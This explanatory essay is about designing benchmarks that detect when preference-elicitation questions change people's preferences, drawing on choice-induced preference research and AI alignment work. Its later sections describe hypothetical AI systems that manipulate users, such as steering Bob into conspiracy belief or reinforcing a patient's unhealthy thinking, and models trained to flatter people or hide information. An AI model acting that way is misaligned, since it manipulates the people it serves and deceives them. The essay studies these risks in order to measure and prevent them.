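A benchmark could use the same idea. When Pat's choices and prices conflict, the researcher would show her both, ask which she stands by, and score the predictor against that answer. The researcher would have to avoid the pressure that Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer applied and let her say she doesn't know.

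Sugden doubts that this will settle as many cases as Kahneman hoped. Pat's opinion about which answer is really hers could depend on when and how the researcher asks. Kahneman accepted that some conflicts have no resolution. People often choose differently between two medical programs when the descriptions count lives saved instead of lives lost, though the outcomes are identical. People were dumbfounded when he and Amos Tversky pointed this out, and neither answer felt more like their own. For questions like that, researchers can report how well each method predicts the answers to each wording, but they have no true preference to rank the methods against.

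## How can a benchmark measure the influence of its own questions?

An elicitation method can score well partly because its questions changed the choices it later has to predict. To measure this effect, researchers need to know what people would have chosen if nobody had questioned them.

### The check in the GATE experiments

In 2023, Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed participants' preferences. All participants judged a set of test items at the end. For each item, the researchers compared the share of yes answers among people who had answered GPT-4's questions with the share among people who had written a paragraph about their preferences. The shares were generally close, so the researchers concluded that the questions had not changed participants' preferences.

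This comparison could easily have missed an influence from the questions, because writing a paragraph about one's tastes is also a form of elicitation. Some readers may decide that they are "science people" while writing, and others may decide the same while answering GPT-4's questions. The two groups would then give similar judgments, even if both had moved away from what they would ordinarily have said.

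Group shares also miss changes that cancel out. If 6 of 30 people switch from yes to no on an article and 6 others switch from no to yes, the share of yes answers stays the same, even though 40% of the group changed their minds. Participants judged the items only after the elicitation, so individual changes can't be identified from the data.

The groups were also small. In the news task, 30 people wrote a paragraph and 92 answered GPT-4's questions. If half of readers accept an article, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a 15-point difference on one article.

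Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test items. Li and colleagues told them not to follow the transcript where it conflicted with their intuition, but couldn't check whether they complied. Someone who rereads "I try to avoid politics" might reject a political article she would otherwise have accepted. That would raise the method's score without any change in her preferences.

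### Adding a group that answers no questions

A better test randomly assigns participants to two groups, so that the groups differ only by chance. One group answers the method's questions for five minutes. The other spends five minutes on an unrelated task, such as a word puzzle, so that the time between measurements is the same for both.

Everyone judges the same articles before and after those five minutes. The researcher counts how many answers each person changed, so changes in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Suppose people who were asked no questions change 12% of their answers, and people who were questioned change 20%. The 12% includes slips and other changes that would have happened without the questions, so the remaining 8 percentage points are attributable to the questioning.

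The share of preferences that changed is slightly higher than 8%, because a slip can hide a change. If both groups slipped equally often, the share is about 10.5%, by the same calculation as for preferences that reverse over a week. It would be even higher if the questions also made people answer more carefully, because slips would then explain less of the 20%. Repeating some articles within the second round would show whether the questioned group had become more consistent.

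If the share of changed answers has a standard deviation of 12 points across people, an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect requires about 35 people per group. The same chance of detecting a 3-point effect requires about 250 per group.

A *delayed retest* shows whether the effect lasts. Suppose both groups judge the articles again a week later, and their answers differ from the first round in 15% of cases for the group asked nothing and 17% for the questioned group. The difference between the groups has then fallen from 8 points to 2. The remaining 2 points matter most for a service that questions people once and uses the answers for months, but all 8 matter for one that makes a recommendation immediately.

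The researcher can also split the questioned group in two and word the questions in opposite directions. Half the readers are asked "What do you enjoy about science articles?" and the other half "What puts you off science articles?" If 61% of the first half and 49% of the second half then accept the science articles, the wording made a 12-point difference.

A benchmark that compares two wordings of a question also needs a group that is asked nothing, because both wordings may push people the same way. Suppose 58% of people given one wording and 57% of people given the other were willing to read about science, compared with 50% of the group asked nothing. The wording would hardly matter, but bringing up science at all would have made people more willing to read about it.

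Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend similar checks for the human ratings used to train language models. They want datasets to repeat items across sessions, include reworded versions, and randomize presentation order. They also warn that consistency checks miss some problems. For example, a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable answers to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

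### When the first measurement has an effect

Judging articles at the start is also a kind of questioning. It may remind Pat of interests she had forgotten, or she may repeat her first answers later to appear consistent. To find out, researchers can add two groups that skip the first round, a layout that psychologists call the Solomon four-group design. Suppose these are the shares of science articles that each group accepts at the end:

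| | Judged articles at the start | Skipped the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned | 66% | 57% |
| Asked nothing | 54% | 50% |

The first round raises acceptance by 4 points even without any questioning. It also makes people more responsive to the questions, whose effect is 12 points with a first round and 7 without. A news service that won't ask new users to judge test articles first should expect the 7-point effect.

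The groups that skip the first round provide only averages, so opposite changes can cancel out again. These averages can show that the first round pushed people in a common direction, but not that it pushed some readers towards science and others away from it.

### An apparent change in fixed preferences

Psychologists faced a similar measurement problem when they studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one down. For decades, psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

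Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 readers each rank article A two places above article B. Rankings contain errors, and 25 of these readers actually prefer B. When offered the choice, those 25 pick B and the other 75 pick A. On the second ranking, all 100 put the article they picked four places ahead of the other.

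A's average lead across the whole group is still two places (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4). But the chosen article has gained two places on the rejected one among the 75 readers and six among the 25, an average of three. The choice showed which readers' first rankings had been misleading, and the second ranking partly corrected those errors.

Some older studies had a control group that ranked the items twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. Researchers typically excluded people who chose the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter of the total. They couldn't exclude the same kind of people from the control group, because nobody knew what its members would have chosen.

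Chen and Risen solved this by letting the control group choose too, but only after the second ranking, so any spreading in that group can't be an effect of the choice. They tested this by asking people to choose between the art prints they had ranked 7th and 9th out of 15. The table shows how many places the chosen print gained on the rejected one between the two rankings.

| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
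|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Study 2 (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In Study 1, most of the apparent change came from existing preferences, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The older method of analysis gave a significant effect on the same data (p = 0.046). In Study 2, participants knew they would receive the print they chose, and about half of the spreading remained after subtracting the control group's. The difference between the groups was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

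The control group's spreading wasn't an attempt to justify the first ranking either. If it had been, everyone would have moved the 7th print further ahead of the 9th, but people who later chose the 9th print moved it up.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences produce spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the proof is incorrect, though they recover the result in a restricted form. One weak step is the assumption that the average gap between two items stays the same on the second ranking. Part of the first gap may be due to luck, in which case the gap would tend to shrink. In Chen and Risen's control groups, however, the average gap hardly changed. Their experimental evidence doesn't depend on the proof, because the spreading in those groups came before the choice.

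### Does choosing change preferences after all?

Two studies of 80 and 100 people were too small to rule out a moderate effect of choosing. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 later studies whose designs avoid the artifact, with 2,191 participants in total. They estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that selective publication explained it.

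Other researchers avoided the artifact by preventing existing preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice between them, and their ratings changed. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated the destinations they had chosen more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than having a computer make it.

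The effect may not occur in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions that found no support for it. The average of 0.40 is still good evidence that choosing can change preferences, but it is a poor estimate of how much a particular set of elicitation questions will change them. Pairwise comparison methods involve dozens of choices, so their designers have reason to measure the effect directly.

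### Questioning the control group at the end

Chen and Risen's solution also works for elicitation benchmarks. The researcher can question the control group after the second round of judgments, rather than leaving it unquestioned. The researcher can then still measure how judgments change without questioning, and also gets a predictor for each member of the group.

These predictors matter if the researcher wants to know whether people moved towards the system's predictions. The researcher might look only at articles where a reader's first judgment contradicted the predictor, and count how often the reader later switches to the predictor's side. If readers slip on 10% of judgments, the predictor identifies 80% of true preferences, and nobody's preferences change, readers would still switch on 35% of those articles, because nearly a third of the contradictions were slips. Across all articles,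 their judgments would change on 18%. A control group questioned at the end would show a similar 35%, so the researcher wouldn't mistake it for influence.

The first-round judgments are also useful for scoring, because the predictor never saw them and Pat made them before the method could influence her. Suppose the questioned group's predictors match 74% of its first-round judgments and 84% of its second-round ones, while the control group's match 75% and 76%. Accuracy rose by 10 points in the questioned group and 1 in the control group, so about 9 points of the second-round score come from the questions changing people's judgments.

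### Reflection or unwanted influence?

Those 9 points might not be a fault. A question may have reminded Pat how much she enjoyed a long article on black holes last month. Or it may have implied that intelligent people read long articles, and she went along with the suggestion. The statistics could be the same in both cases, but most people would welcome the first change and object to the second.

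Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems that can change what a person wants. Let θ₀, θ₁ and so on stand for the person's state of mind at each step, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that follows policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

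A system influences a person's preferences if their likely course differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. A benchmark can estimate what would have happened without the system by including a group that is asked nothing. This definition covers both good and bad influence.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective.

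### Which preferences to score against

A benchmark faces the same decision when it selects the choices a predictor has to match.

The simplest way to prevent a method from benefiting from its own influence is to score it against *preferences before questioning*. But people may not have thought about the subject yet, so a method that helps Pat notice something she cares about would lose points for it. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

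Using people's preferences from before the interaction doesn't remove every incentive to influence them either, if the system later acts on their behalf. In another of their examples, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate living as one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and leaves him unhappy.

Most tests of held-out choices use *preferences right after questioning*, which reflect anything the person has just learned. A method can therefore score well by making people easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People judge a response after reading it, so training may reward models for flattering them or hiding information.

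Measuring *preferences after a delay* gives passing effects of the questions time to fade, but the holiday ratings suggest that some effects last. Pat's preferences may also have changed by then for unrelated reasons, such as an injury that kept her from playing tennis, and the method would lose points for failing to predict that change.

Carroll and colleagues consider a related standard, the preferences a person would have had without the system. This standard allows for natural change, but gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than those. These preferences also can't be observed for any one person. The group that was asked no questions shows only how readers like Pat change on average, so it can't establish what Pat herself would have wanted.

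The remaining option is *preferences endorsed on reflection*. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tests something close to this. A model writes plain-language statements of what it has inferred about a participant, and the participant affirms or removes each one. In another version, the model preselects a level such as "like" or "love", which the participant can change.

Endorsement can itself be a product of the influence. After becoming a conspiracy theorist, Bob would endorse what the system had done to him. Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection, such as how long people should think and what they should know. Asking for endorsement can also influence the answer. For example, a participant may accept a preselected "like" just because it is already there. Researchers could test for this by mixing in statements inferred about somebody else. If people affirm 85% of the statements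 inferred about them and 60% of those inferred about somebody else, much of the apparent endorsement is politeness or inattention.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system may do almost nothing. One of the cautious objectives avoids deciding which of a person's preferences are right. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

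A benchmark could adapt this by testing whether a method's recommendation beats the no-questions baseline's, both by Pat's judgments before questioning and by her judgments afterwards. Suppose that out of 100 recommendations, 60 are better by the earlier judgments, 72 by the later ones, and 55 by both. The method deserves credit for those 55 whichever judgments we trust. Another 22 are better by only one set of judgments, so whether they count as improvements depends on which set the researcher chooses.

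Carroll and colleagues warn that their standard can be too strict. Inaction always meets it, and when a person's possible preferences conflict enough, inaction may be the only policy that does.
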